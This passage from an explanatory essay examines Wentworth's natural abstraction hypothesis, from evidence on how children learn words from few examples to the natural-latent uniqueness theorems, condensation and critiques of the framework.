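The formula gives such large numbers because it has to work for any set of candidates, however similar they are. The examples are also random objects, almost none of which are cows. A wrong candidate may misclassify only slightly more than 5% of objects, and each example then has only that chance of exposing it. 290 examples are enough to guarantee success, but many learners will need fewer.

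An adult who points at cows gives the child much better evidence than randomly chosen objects would. If the wrong concepts also cover few cows, and do so independently, each example rules out all but one in 1,000 of them. The table compares how many examples are needed. The first row assumes that the learner can always find a question that halves the remaining candidates, and the other two allow a 5% chance of failure.

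| Evidence | Effect of each example on wrong candidates | Examples for 100,000 candidates | Examples for 1 billion candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-chosen yes-or-no questions | Eliminates half | 17 | 30 |
| Random objects, labelled yes or no | Has at least a 5% chance of eliminating each bad one | About 290 | About 475 |
| Cows that an adult points at | Leaves 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 4 |

Discreteness helps justify the assumption that wrong concepts cover few cows. If cow-like concepts formed a continuum, some wrong ones would differ from the right one on only one cow in a million, and three cows would almost never reveal the difference. When wide gaps separate concepts, every wrong one differs from the right one in a substantial share of cases. A learner who is approximately right must then have exactly the right concept, apart from the small variation between people's versions of it.

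But wide gaps between candidate meanings are not enough. "Dog" and "animal" are far apart, since most animals are not dogs, but every dog is also an animal, so pointing at dogs can't show a child which of the two a word means. The child also needs examples that distinguish the candidates, or a reason to prefer one when several fit.

### Which steps are deductions?

The number of possible meanings and the limit on what a few examples can convey are mathematical facts. So if people do learn words from a few examples, they must favour some meanings heavily over others from the start.

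A learner might not choose from a small set of meanings, but instead allow every possible meaning and give nearly all of its prior probability to a few. Neural networks seem to be more like this. Filan mentioned in the interview that they can memorize random labels for images made of random pixels, which shows that they can represent very unnatural categories. But this takes them longer than learning to classify real images.

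The claim that children form concepts before they hear the words is also an inference, though a plausible one. Hearing the same word for several animals might instead prompt a child to look for something they have in common. The two-stage account predicts that a child who knows neither "cow" nor "horse" can already tell the two kinds apart.

Successful communication is evidence that speakers and learners have matching concepts, but only for the cases that have come up. When the adult nods at the second cow, he and the toddler have agreed about two animals, but they might still disagree about a bison.

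The step from shared concepts to natural abstractions is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Wentworth said in the AXRP interview that natural abstractions "would provide an obvious natural answer" to the puzzle. Alternatively, evolution may have given all humans some of the same categories, or people may agree because they have similar senses and needs. These explanations would account equally well for a toddler and an adult agreeing about cows, but they give less reason to expect the same concepts in a mind with a different history.

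Word learning is even weaker evidence that there are gaps between natural abstractions. If two concepts of "cow" differed on only one cow in a million, an adult could have one and a toddler the other, and they would probably never notice the difference.

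## Does learning from a few examples require a discrete set of meanings?

Wentworth's argument starts from the premise that people learn words from a handful of examples. A toddler who correctly points at the second cow she sees seems to have done this, but most of the time when a child hears a word, its meaning is much harder to work out. The argument also assumes that fast learning requires a fairly short list of separate candidate meanings, but a strong preference for some meanings over others might be enough.

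### How much one example tells a child

Infants learn their first words slowly. *Easy Words* (Gleitman and Trueswell, 2020), a review of research on early vocabulary, reports that children say only about 100 words at 18 months. Their vocabulary then grows much faster, at about the time they start putting words together.

To find out how much a child could learn just by watching, Gillette and colleagues (1999) showed adults 40-second clips of parents talking to their children. The sound was off except for a beep when the parent said a particular word. After six clips for each word, the adults identified 40% of the nouns and 15% of the verbs. These were very common words, and the experimenters had told the adults whether each was a noun or a verb.

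Medina and colleagues (2011) made the task more like everyday life. They used 288 clips, six for each of 24 nouns and 24 verbs, and shuffled them so that clips for the same word didn't come in a row. They also didn't tell viewers which words were nouns. Viewers guessed correctly 17% of the time for nouns and 6% for verbs. More than half of the viewers got the word right in only 7% of the clips, all of them for nouns.

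Children aged four and over did worse at this than adults, and they found the same clips informative, so thinking of more interpretations than a child would doesn't seem to be why adults do badly. The camera angle doesn't seem to explain the results either. In a study with easier clips, limited to play with objects in view, viewers were right 58% of the time whether the camera was on the child's head or across the room.

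In the clear clips, the parent tended to name the object just after it came into view, or just after the parent or child turned to look at it. When Trueswell and colleagues (2016) moved the beep by even a second or two, viewers guessed correctly less often. An adult who points at a cow and says "cow" is therefore giving an unusually good example.

We can estimate how long a child would have to wait for a clear example. About 20 of the 288 clips were clear, all of them among the 144 clips for nouns, so roughly one noun clip in seven was clear. If clear examples were spread evenly, a child would need to hear a noun about seven times, on average, to get one, and about 20 times to have a 95% chance of at least one. Some children wait much longer than others. Cartmill and colleagues (2013) found that viewers could guess what parents were saying 45% of the time in the clearest family and only 5%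 in the least clear. Children from the clearer families tended to have larger vocabularies three years later, even after the researchers accounted for how much the parents talked.

Wentworth has said that the same puzzle arises whether the toddler learns a word from a single example, takes a few tries, or has already heard it a few times. Even 10,000 uses of a word would supply far too little information to find its meaning through an unrestricted search, so children must favour some meanings over others whether they need two examples or several hundred.

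### One guess at a time

In the earlier calculations, two or three cows eliminated nearly all of 100,000 wrong concepts, assuming the learner keeps track of every candidate. Gleitman and Trueswell argue that real learners remember only one. In their "propose-but-verify" account, a child guesses a meaning and checks it the next time she hears the word. If it doesn't fit, she drops it and guesses again from what is in front of her.

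In a second experiment, Medina and colleagues gave adults five clips for each word, with a nonsense word such as "dax" in place of the beep. One of the nonsense words meant "horse", and all five of its clips showed a horse, which a viewer who compared them carefully could have noticed. But viewers who had guessed wrongly did no better on the next clip than people who saw that clip first. A viewer who had guessed "sheep" looked for another sheep, didn't find one, and started again without remembering the earlier horses. Woodard and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in two- and three-year-olds, using photographs of animals.

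Learning this way is slower than eliminating many candidates at once, but it can still work. If a learner has a 17% chance of guessing a noun's meaning correctly each time and always drops wrong guesses, her first correct guess will come on about the sixth occasion, on average. She may then drop it, because parents often talk about things that aren't there. In the least informative clips from one study, the object was present only about half the time.

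A learner who considers one meaning at a time will succeed within a few tries only if the right meaning is often among the first that come to mind. This learner therefore depends on good candidates even more than one who can eliminate thousands of meanings at once.

### Words that pointing can't teach

Some words are hard to learn from any number of scenes. People who watch someone jumping usually think of "jump", but people who watch someone thinking rarely come up with "think". Gleitman and Trueswell propose that children learn these words partly from sentences. Suppose a child knows the words "chef" and "cake" but not the verb in "The chef baked the cake." If she can tell that the chef is the subject, she might guess that the verb means "bake", whereas "poison" would be a better guess if she thought the cake was the subject.

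Gillette and colleagues tested this by giving some adults only the structure of parents' sentences, with nonsense words in place of the real ones, as in "The florp blepped the dax." These adults identified more verbs than those who watched the silent clips, and did especially well with abstract ones. But sentence structure can show only that laughing involves one participant, not that it involves going "ha-ha".

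Wentworth and Lorell's own model of word meanings is for words that name things that are easy to point at. In their June 2024 essay, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, they consider rigid objects such as teacups. A learner groups similar shapes together and similar motions together, then attaches nouns to the groups of shapes and verbs to the groups of motions. "Teacup" names a group of shapes and "free fall" a group of motions. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that one named example could be enough to label a group. They also list the model's many gaps, including adjectives, things that bend, and the question of which features the learner should compare. A word like "think" is even harder for the model to cover, because thinking has no typical path through space.

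### A shared prior instead of a short list

The essay concludes that a word can't have very many possible meanings. One commenter replied that this doesn't follow, because there could be an immense number of possible meanings as long as speaker and learner favour the same few.

The commenter compared this to Alice searching the galaxy for Bob when he can send her very little information. If he says "the moon", she knows he probably means Earth's moon, because they both come from Earth, and she knows it has only one habitable base. Bob could have specified any point in the galaxy with a long enough message, but someone who watched them play a few rounds might conclude that there were only a few places to hide.

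Wentworth mostly accepted this. He said he should have claimed only that the set of meanings "with significant prior probability" is small. When someone suggested measuring this by the entropy of the prior, he agreed it would probably capture the idea, but thought the idea was useful even without a precise measure.

Entropy can be low even when the number of candidates is infinite. Suppose a learner gives the first meaning a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on for ever. The entropy is

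1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + … = 2 bits

On average, the learner is therefore only as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely meanings. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (Blythe, Smith and Smith, 2014) relies on a similar imbalance, because most of its infinitely many wrong meanings rarely fit the situation.

However, a child can't favour the same few meanings for every word, because different words mostly mean different things. Suppose she will eventually learn 10,000 words, each with a different meaning. The prior that works best on average across those words gives each meaning a probability of 1 in 10,000. Identifying a word's meaning then takes log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. If a clear example supplies about ten bits, as when an adult's pointing at a cow rules out all but one in 1,000 wrong concepts, she would need one or two such examples per word. The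 situation also helps, since a new word is more likely to mean "spoon" in a kitchen than in a field.

A strong prior helps only if it matches the speaker's. In the earlier example, the child who hears "apple" gave 60% to the fruit, 30% to the bowl and 10% to the cloth. If speakers in that situation mean each thing as often as she expects, she needs 1.30 bits on average to find the right one. An equally strong prior with 10% for the fruit and 60% for the cloth would lead her to the wrong thing, and she would need about 2.59 bits on average.

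The shared-prior objection shows that people could learn words quickly without a short list of possible meanings, but the meanings they favour could still be effectively discrete. If the prior over a continuous range of meanings had a few tall, narrow peaks and almost nothing in between, a learner would behave much as if she were choosing from a discrete set. Those peaks could come from the structure of the world, as Wentworth's hypothesis requires, or from the human brain.

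### Why two people might favour the same meanings

Steven Byrnes, another writer on AI alignment, prefers the explanation based on the brain. He agrees that children form concepts before attaching words to them, but he thinks people's concepts match because "all humans have almost the same learning algorithm" and grow up in similar surroundings. He doubts that anyone could describe those concepts except as whatever a human brain would learn.

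Byrnes listed words that seem to depend on particular features of human minds. Wentworth called the list one of the most useful objections he had received in four years of work on natural abstractions, though he accepted some of the examples more readily than others.

| Word or phrase | What Byrnes thinks it depends on | Wentworth's reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Behind" | Someone viewing a scene from a particular place | This may require vision, but probably not a human way of learning |
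| "Edge", "dappled" | How the human brain processes images | Researchers found similar features in artificial vision networks |
| "Salient" | A mind that can focus its attention | One could probably describe attention without describing most of human learning |
| "Contaminate" | A person with preferences | The word's connotations probably do depend on human learning |
| "Butterfingers" | An ability to follow colourful analogies | Analogies are a large part of language, and seem to depend on human learning |

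A mind that has seen the same world as humans but learns in a different way will probably have the concept of a cow if Wentworth is right. If Byrnes is right, it might divide farm animals into different categories, even if it predicts their behaviour just as well as we do.

Another commenter suggested that language makes people's concepts more alike. We each see the world from our own position, but we usually describe it in ways that don't depend on where we are standing. People may think in these terms partly because they need to talk to each other. If so, communication would help produce shared concepts as well as require them. Wentworth said he hadn't thought of this. The suggestion is a problem for the argument from word learning, because speakers could have matching concepts even if the world didn't favour those concepts over others.

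Personal experience can give people different priors. In the same discussion, Byrnes described someone who was traumatized by a squirrel ten years ago and now thinks of the possibility of another attack whenever they make a decision, though nobody around them would. Such a person might misunderstand a new word that someone shouted in a park. They would still have the same concept of a squirrel as everyone else, so people can have different priors even when they share concepts.

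### What children assume about new words

Psychologists have described several biases that lead learners to favor some meanings of a new word over others. Children tend to assume that a new word refers to a whole object rather than to one of its parts or its material. They also often extend the word to other things of the same shape. For example, if they learn a word for one spoon, they will apply it to other spoons before they apply it to forks.

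Children also tend to assume that two words don't mean the same thing. Suppose a child who knows the word "tree" sees a tree and an unfamiliar creature, a slug with wings. If someone says "zib", she will probably decide that it means the slug. The assumption can also help when one concept includes another. A child who already calls a dalmatian a "dog" has a reason to look for another meaning when she hears "dalmatian". But the assumption misleads her if the new word means the same as one she already knows.

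If nobody names anything, children often put a dog with its food, because the two go together in daily life. When they hear a word for the dog, they are more likely to look for another dog. Children can group things either way, and hearing a word changes which way they choose. This bias complicates the idea that children finish forming a concept and then attach a word to it. A child may well have the concept of a dog beforehand, but hearing a name also gives her a reason to choose that concept over others.

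The biases are part of the prior that human learners share. Some may be useful to any mind that moves objects, since the parts of a rigid object move together. Others may be specific to humans. A learner without these biases could still find the right meaning, but would need more examples.

### Why three dalmatians are better evidence than one

A prior also has to help a child choose between broad and narrow meanings. One commenter on the 2024 essay asked how a baby who hears her father call the family pet a dog could tell that the word covers other dogs but not all animals. Wentworth answered that he and Lorell didn't yet know.

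In 2007, the psychologists Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum argued that a learner should lean towards the narrower meaning of a word as similar examples accumulate. If a word meant "dog", three examples picked at random would be unlikely to all be dalmatians. The same reasoning lets a child doubt that a word means "animal" when an adult's first three examples are all dogs.

Suppose one animal in ten is a dog and one dog in fifty is a dalmatian. Before seeing any examples, a child gives 90% to "dog", 9% to "animal" and 1% to "dalmatian". If the speaker picks examples at random from whatever the word covers, the chance of picking a dalmatian is 1 if the word means "dalmatian", 1/50 if it means "dog" and 1/500 if it means "animal". For n examples, the child multiplies her prior for each meaning by that chance n times:

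- "Dalmatian": 0.01 × 1
- "Dog": 0.90 × (1/50)^n
- "Animal": 0.09 × (1/500)^n

She then divides each result by the total, so the probabilities add up to 1. After one dalmatian, "dog" is still the best guess, at about 64%, with "dalmatian" at 35%. After two, "dalmatian" rises to about 97%, and after three it is above 99.9%.

As in the kennel, the result depends on how the speaker chose the examples. If the speaker names whichever animals happen to walk past, the child's probabilities should stay at 90%, 9% and 1%, however many dalmatians she sees.

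None of this requires the candidates to be discrete. Suppose a fishing village has a word for fish of a certain size, and a visitor hears people use it for three fish, the smallest 20 centimetres long and the largest 30. The word could cover any range that includes these lengths. Suppose the visitor starts with no preference for any particular size or scale, and assumes that the villagers pick their examples at random from the range. If r is the spread of the n examples so far, the chance that the word also covers a fish longer than the largest by a distance d is

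1 / (1 + d/r)^(n − 1)

For a 35-centimetre fish, d is 5 and r is 10, so after three examples the chance is about 44%. With ten examples, all between 20 and 30 centimetres long, it would be less than 3%. The visitor can learn roughly what the word means from a few examples and gradually refine that understanding, but will never know the exact limits.

### Getting close in a continuous space

The same trade-off between speed and precision appears when concepts differ in many ways at once. Suppose every concept is a point in a space with ten dimensions, with no gaps anywhere. People can communicate well enough if the learner finds the speaker's point to within a tenth of the range in each dimension. Dividing each dimension into ten equal parts gives

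10^10 cells, or log₂(10^10) ≈ 33 bits

If each clear example could supply ten bits, four examples would be enough. Someone could therefore learn a word from a handful of examples even if meanings form a continuum, as long as they don't have to match the speaker's meaning exactly. Each halving of the permitted error adds ten bits, because it doubles the number of divisions along each of the ten dimensions, so an exact match would take infinitely many bits.

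Ten bits per example is optimistic, however, because in a continuum an example that fits one concept usually fits its neighbours too. A learner can instead average the examples to estimate the concept's centre, but the estimate improves slowly once it is fairly good.

For example, suppose that along one dimension, examples differ from the speaker's concept with a standard deviation of 1. The average of n examples then has a typical error of 1/√n. If there are no gaps between possible concepts, that error stays in the learner's version of the concept. But if the learner knows that there are only two possible concepts, 4 units apart, she can choose whichever is closer to the average. She will be wrong only if the average is more than 2 units from the speaker's concept, toward the other one.

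| Number of examples | Typical error in a continuum | Chance of choosing the wrong one of two concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.50 | About 1 in 32,000 |
| 9 | 0.33 | About 1 in a billion |

Nine examples reduce a learner's error in locating a meaning on a continuum by only two-thirds, but with the same nine examples the learner will almost certainly choose correctly between two separate concepts.

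Comparing many properties can make up for having few examples. Suppose a learner sees one example of each of two unfamiliar kinds of animal. She compares D properties, each of which varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 within both kinds. The kinds' averages differ by 1 on every property, so the two kinds overlap heavily on each one, and no single property is much use for telling them apart. She then groups a third animal with whichever example is closer overall. The squared distance to the wrong example exceeds the squared distance to the right one by D on average, with a standard deviation of √(20D). She will be wrong about 16% of the time with 20 properties, but only about 1% of the time with 100.

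This learner needs only a space in which different kinds of animal are far apart, not a list of candidate meanings. She can sort most animals correctly after seeing one of each kind. But an example may be unusual for its kind, so she would still be unsure about animals that fall between two kinds.

### Finding exactly the right concept

Discreteness is most useful for explaining how a learner could get from a rough idea to exactly the right concept. Suppose the possible concepts lie at the whole numbers on a line, and Alice's is at 3. Her examples lead Bob to estimate 3.2. Since he knows that nothing lies between 3 and 4, he chooses 3, the nearer of the two. He will find Alice's concept whenever his estimate is off by less than half the gap between neighboring concepts. If the concepts formed a continuum, he would have no reason to move from 3.2.

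Natural abstractions are only approximately discrete, so Bob's version of the concept may still differ slightly from Alice's. He uses her examples to work out which concept she means, and fills in the details from everything else he has seen. For instance, he could learn the word "cow" from her but learn how big cows usually are from hundreds of cows she never mentioned. When he teaches the word to Carol, she can get the details from her own observations instead of copying his.

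This matters when a word passes through many people. Suppose each person learns it from one other, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. In a continuum the errors accumulate, and after 100 people the meaning will typically have moved by

0.1 × √100 = 1

It has moved by the distance between two of the concepts in Alice and Bob's example. If the concepts are at the whole numbers, a learner chooses the wrong one only if the error is more than 0.5, which is five standard deviations. An error that large happens about once in 1.7 million times, so the chance that anyone in the chain chooses the wrong concept is about 1 in 17,000.

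The protection depends on wide gaps. If the standard deviation were 0.25 instead of 0.1, each person would have about a 4.6% chance of choosing the wrong concept, and the chance of at least one mistake over 100 people would be 99%. The mistakes would also be larger than in a continuum, because anyone who made one would choose a different concept.

Real languages pass through whole communities, though, rather than a single line of speakers. Suppose 100 children in each generation learn a word from the community as a whole, each with an independent error of 0.1. Their errors largely cancel out, so the community's average moves by only about 0.01 per generation. After 100 generations, it will typically have moved by 0.1. People alive at the same time would understand each other well throughout, even though the meaning was slowly changing and nothing held it in place.

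People can also correct each other. If Alice and Bob start 0.2 apart, and each moves a quarter of the way towards the other whenever they notice a misunderstanding, the distance between them halves each time and is less than 0.01 after five corrections. Another commenter on the 2024 essay pointed to work by Warglien and Gärdenfors, who treat communication as a "meeting of minds" between people with different continuous spaces of meaning. They represent concepts as convex regions, meaning that anything directly between two examples of a concept is also an example of it. Under suitable conditions, a theorem then guarantees that the two people could settle on at least one meaning, but not that they would find it or that another pair would settle on the same one.

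Distinguishing discrete concepts from a continuum requires looking at the mistakes learners make. If concepts are discrete, learners should mostly be either right or clearly wrong, whereas on a continuum many should be slightly wrong. The viewers in Medina and colleagues' experiments seem to fit the first pattern, since someone who guessed "sheep" had the wrong animal altogether. But they had to write their guesses as words, which are separate whether or not the concepts behind them are. In a better test, researchers would have people apply a new word to a smoothly changing series of objects and check whether different learners stop applying it at the same point.

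## Do the theorems about natural latents show that abstractions are discrete?

People could learn words from a few examples even if meanings formed a continuum, so word learning can't show that natural abstractions are discrete. Wentworth and Lorell also have a mathematical argument that doesn't depend on how children learn. They define a "natural latent" by two conditions and prove that any two natural latents over the same observations carry the same information. But the proof covers only one set of observations at a time, so a continuum of slightly different sets of observations could still produce a continuum of slightly different concepts.

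### Two copies of a newspaper

Suppose two copies of a newspaper have the same text, but each has its own random smudges, none bad enough to hide a word. Let X₁ be everything on the first copy and X₂ be everything on the second. The text is a latent variable, Λ, that explains why the copies are so alike.

The text satisfies mediation, because once you know it, studying one copy won't help you predict anything more about the other:

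P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

It also satisfies redundancy, because you can read it from either copy alone. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Many variables satisfy one condition but not the other. You can read the headline from either copy, but it isn't a mediator, because the copies also share the rest of the text. The text together with the first copy's smudges is a mediator, but you can't work out those smudges from the second copy. A natural latent has to satisfy both conditions, so it contains everything the two copies share and nothing else.

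Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Once an observer knows the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk barely help predict those in a distant chunk.

When there are more than two observations, redundancy can be defined more or less strictly. *Natural Latents* (2025) requires that each observation alone be enough to determine the latent. Earlier work by the same authors required only that an observer could still recover the latent after losing any one observation. For example, any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a loaded die give a good estimate of its bias, but a single roll doesn't. The 2025 paper meets the stricter requirement by treating the first 500 rolls as one observation and the last 500 as another.

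### Why two natural latents must match

The simplest case has a short proof. If X₁ and X₂ each determine a variable R on their own, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, then Λ also determines R.

Fix a value of Λ, and let p be the probability that the reading from X₁ is some particular value r. The two readings always match, so the probability that both are r is also p. But given Λ the readings are independent, so the probability that both are r is p × p. Therefore

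p = p²

and p must be 0 or 1. For each value of Λ, then, only one reading is possible, so Λ determines R. If R is continuous, the same argument applies to the probability that it falls within any given range.

Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same two observations. Alice's is a mediator and Bob's can be read from either observation, so hers determines his. The same argument with the names swapped shows that his determines hers. Alice and Bob may use different labels or units, but their latents contain the same information.

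It also follows that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains at least as much information, and the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable. Two kinds of mind therefore have a reason to use it: a mind with little memory will want the smallest summary that still explains how two parts of the world are related, and a mind with unreliable senses will want to know as much as it can without depending on any one input. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as a reason to expect convergence, not as a proof.

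### Translating between Alice and Bob

The 2025 paper gives conditions under which Alice can be sure that her concept is a function of Bob's, without knowing what Bob's concept is. She needs to assume that she and Bob make the same predictions about the observations, that they divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂, and that each of them uses a latent variable that fully explains how X₁ and X₂ are related.

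Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. Bob's concept could be far more detailed than hers. In the newspaper example, his might be "everything on the first copy, smudges included", and she could still work out the text from it. But if her concept included the first copy's smudges and his was "everything on the second copy", she could not translate his concept into hers.

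The guarantee holds in only one direction. Bob can't recover the smudges from Alice's concept of the text, so the two concepts match exactly only if his is natural too. A mind that only partly explains the relation between X₁ and X₂, perhaps because it has too little memory, doesn't satisfy the assumptions.

Real observations rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so the paper also proves an approximate version. If Λ fails to satisfy mediation by ε₁ bits, and someone who sees either observation is left with at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about R, then someone who knows Λ is left with at most

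ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits

For example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Before she starts, she thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The coin's bias is an exact mediator between the two batches, so ε₁ is 0. She can nearly always predict one batch's majority result from the other batch, unless the coin is close to fair. Her average uncertainty is 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority result.

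The majority result is not a natural latent, because two batches that both come up mostly heads still have more in common, such as whether the proportion is nearer 60% or 90%. "More than 50% heads", "more than 52% heads" and every cut-off in between are approximately redundant in the same way, so redundant variables can form a continuum. The theorem excludes these variables as natural latents because each leaves out something that the batches share.

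### Two clusterings of the same irises

In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell tested their bounds using a well-known dataset that gives the length and width of the petals and sepals of about 150 irises. They ran a standard algorithm twice, from different starting points, to sort the flowers into bell-shaped clusters. If cluster labels are natural latents, someone who knows a flower's label from one run should be able to work out its label from the other.

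The algorithm assumes that the four measurements are independent within each cluster, so mediation holds exactly in both models. To measure redundancy, Wentworth and Lorell calculated how much information about the label was lost when they left out each measurement in turn. Leaving out the most important measurement lost 0.09 bits in the first run and 0.18 in the second, and leaving out the least important lost about 0.01 or less. The bound for each run is the sum of its four redundancy errors, plus the uncertainty that remains about its label when all four measurements are known.

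| Bits | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the label | 1.570 | 1.571 |
| Sum of the redundancy errors | 0.168 | 0.246 |
| Uncertainty about the label, given all four measurements | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Bound on uncertainty about the label, given the other run's label | 0.366 | 0.444 |
| Actual uncertainty, given the other run's label | 0.222 | 0.222 |

The labels matched well. If the disagreements were spread evenly over three clusters of equal size, 0.222 bits would mean the runs disagreed about roughly 3% of the flowers. Some disagreement was inevitable, because each run was unsure about a few flowers even with all the measurements.

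However, the bounds in the table aren't strict guarantees, because the theorem requires both models to make the same predictions about new flowers, and these two made slightly different ones. Wentworth and Lorell didn't know how to include that difference in the bounds, so they left it out.

The test was also easy, because both runs used the same algorithm, flowers and four measurements. The assumption of independence is false for real irises, since even within a species a flower with long petals tends to have wide ones. The measurements therefore share information about size that the label leaves out. A learner that allowed for this might have used a different latent variable, and the test can't show how closely that variable would have matched.

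### One latent for each choice of observations

Abstractions are discrete only if the spread within a concept is small compared with the gap to the next concept. The theorem limits the spread, because any two approximately natural latents over the same observations must be close. But it gives no minimum gap between latents from different observations.

For example, suppose two clerks in an office independently check an applicant's birth certificate, and each stamps a separate sheet "adult" or "minor". The sheets show nothing else about the applicant. If the office sets adulthood at 18, then "at least 18 years old" is an exact natural latent over the two sheets. If another office sets it at 18 years and one day, the natural latent there is "at least 18 years and one day old". If applicants' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80, the two latents differ for only one applicant in 29,000. Each latent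 satisfies both conditions perfectly, but an office could choose any cut-off, so these natural latents form a continuum.

Wentworth could reply that clerks and legislatures are special, and that ranges of almost identical arrangements are rare in nature. He may be right, at least about objects like gears and trees. But the theorem can't establish this, because it is a claim about which groups of observations the world contains.

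The gear example shows how much depends on the grouping. An observer can estimate both the rotation speed and the temperature from any patch of the gear, so the natural latent over its patches is the pair. Speed alone is redundant but not a mediator, because an observer who knows the speed could still use the warmth of one patch to predict the warmth of another. A pair of blends of speed and temperature would meet the redundancy and mediation conditions equally well.

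Other groupings can separate speed from temperature. Suppose the gear meshes with a second gear that has twice as many teeth and stays cool. The second gear always turns at half the speed of the first, so you can work out either gear's speed from the other's, but you can't do the same with their temperatures. The natural latent over the two gears is therefore speed. If a thermometer touches the first gear, the natural latent over that gear and the thermometer is temperature.

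This works cleanly only if no heat passes between the gears. If their temperatures instead have a bell-shaped joint distribution with a correlation of 0.3, leaving temperature out of the latent causes a mediation error of only 0.07 bits. At a correlation of 0.9, the error is 1.2 bits. Somewhere between these correlations, it becomes unclear whether the gears share one quantity or two.

A word also usually applies to many objects, while a natural latent belongs to one set of observations. A marker pen's redness may be a natural latent over parts of the pen, and a car's redness over parts of the car, but the uniqueness theorem doesn't explain why both are the same property. This question led to *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024). Its theorem is that if a latent is natural over a mixture of different kinds of objects, such as pens and cars, and stays natural when their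 proportions change, then it is also approximately natural over each kind separately. The post leaves the connection to redness for later.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with many groupings at once. Abram Demski introduced it to the forum's readers in a review, *Condensation* (2025). *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) explains how it relates to the theory of natural latents.

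In condensation, a model can have a separate latent variable for every group of observations, each contributing to all the observations in its group and to no others. The model's score on a set of observations is the total entropy of the latent variables that contribute to any of them, counting only what isn't already determined by the variables for larger groups containing the same observations. The score can't be less than the entropy of the observations themselves, and the model is perfect if the two are equal for every set. A model scores badly when describing a small part of the world requires looking up irrelevant information.

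Suppose a gear's speed has eight equally likely values (3 bits) and its temperature has four (2 bits). Observing the gear reveals both quantities, observing a second gear meshed with it reveals only the speed, and reading a thermometer reveals only the temperature. One model stores speed and temperature separately. Another stores two blends of them, and recovering either quantity requires both blends.

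| Observations | Bits they contain | Bits needed with speed and temperature separate | Bits needed with two blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gear | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Meshed gear | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Thermometer | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Meshed gear and thermometer | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first model is perfect, but the second wastes 2 bits when describing only the meshed gear and 3 bits when describing only the thermometer. Condensation therefore gives a reason to prefer speed and temperature to the blends, which the theorem about a single grouping couldn't do.

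Eisenstat also proved an agreement theorem. If two models of the same observations are both perfect, a latent variable in one is a function of the corresponding variable in the other, together with any variables that contribute to all the same observations and to others. No variable in the example contributes to all three observations, so speed must be the same in every perfect model, apart from its labels. The 2026 summary shows that the uniqueness theorem for natural latents is the special case of the agreement theorem in which one latent variable contributes to every observation.

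The summary's example has 36 points on a plane, in four clusters that form two pairs. The best model has a variable for each cluster's centre, one for each pair's centre, and one for the shape that all the clusters share. Its score is good but not perfect, because an observer can only roughly estimate a cluster's centre from one of its points. When scores are imperfect, information can leak from one latent variable into its neighbours, but a more general theorem limits how much two models can then disagree.

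Demski's follow-up post, *Condensation and Relevance*, compares this way of organizing information to the formation of "discrete droplets", while ordinary compression mashes everything together. The droplets are discrete in that the information is divided into separate pieces, and someone can answer a typical question by looking up only a few of them. This doesn't imply wide gaps between the concepts people could have. If the observations included all the offices with different age limits, a perfect model would need to be able to represent each cut-off. Condensation shows how to organize a list of observations that someone has already supplied.

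### Who chooses the variables?

Chan, Lang and Jenner had already objected in their 2023 review that Wentworth's definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. The gear shows how serious this can be. Suppose two patches are the same distance from the axle, and each gives a noisy reading of how fast the metal is drifting. The natural latent is approximately the true drift speed, because both readings are close to it.

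An observer could instead record the average of the two readings and the difference between them. If the readings are 10.1 and 9.9 centimetres per second, the average is 10.0 and the difference is 0.2. These contain the same information as the original readings. But if the drift and the noise are bell-shaped and both readings are equally noisy, the average and the difference are statistically independent. They share no information, so the only natural latent over them is empty.

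Wentworth replied that there is a preferred way to divide up the universe, because causes act locally. The average of two distant patches of metal doesn't have a location the way a single patch does. He therefore thought minds would agree on which parts of the world are near each other, even if they described each part differently. Differences in how they describe a single patch don't matter, because the theorems are only about information, and changing units doesn't add or remove any.

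One reviewer was sceptical, and pointed out that physicists often describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it. That description seems reasonable, although it mixes information from many places. The reviewer added that many overlapping local changes of variables can combine into one that affects a whole system, so a rule that allows only local changes may not exclude much.

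A physicist who studies branches of the quantum wavefunction commented that his field has a similar problem. Researchers there also look for variables recorded in many separate places, and they also need a preferred way to divide the system. Several of them divide it by location in space, because few constraints in physics are more basic.

Location seems a good basis for concepts of physical objects, but many concepts are several steps removed from it. In the iris test, the variables were lengths and widths, not places, and the experimenters gave both runs the same four. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that a full account would have to explain why two minds choose matching measurements. They expect to do this in layers, starting with variables that are local in space and time, but their account still has large gaps. Even if two minds agree about what is near what, they still have to decide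 where one chunk of the world ends and the next begins. Moving the edge of a patch by a millimetre doesn't change what a gear's patches share, but moving the edge of a neighbourhood may slightly change what its residents have in common.

The review also criticized the older theorems for describing what happens in infinite limits, whereas real minds deal with finite systems. Wentworth agreed, and later said that the finite case had been harder than he expected. The work on natural latents partly answers this criticism, because its error bounds apply to finite systems. Wentworth also accepted that several of his main claims lacked theoretical support. For instance, he had more or less assumed that the information shared between distant parts of a system would fit into a few numbers, and conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited".

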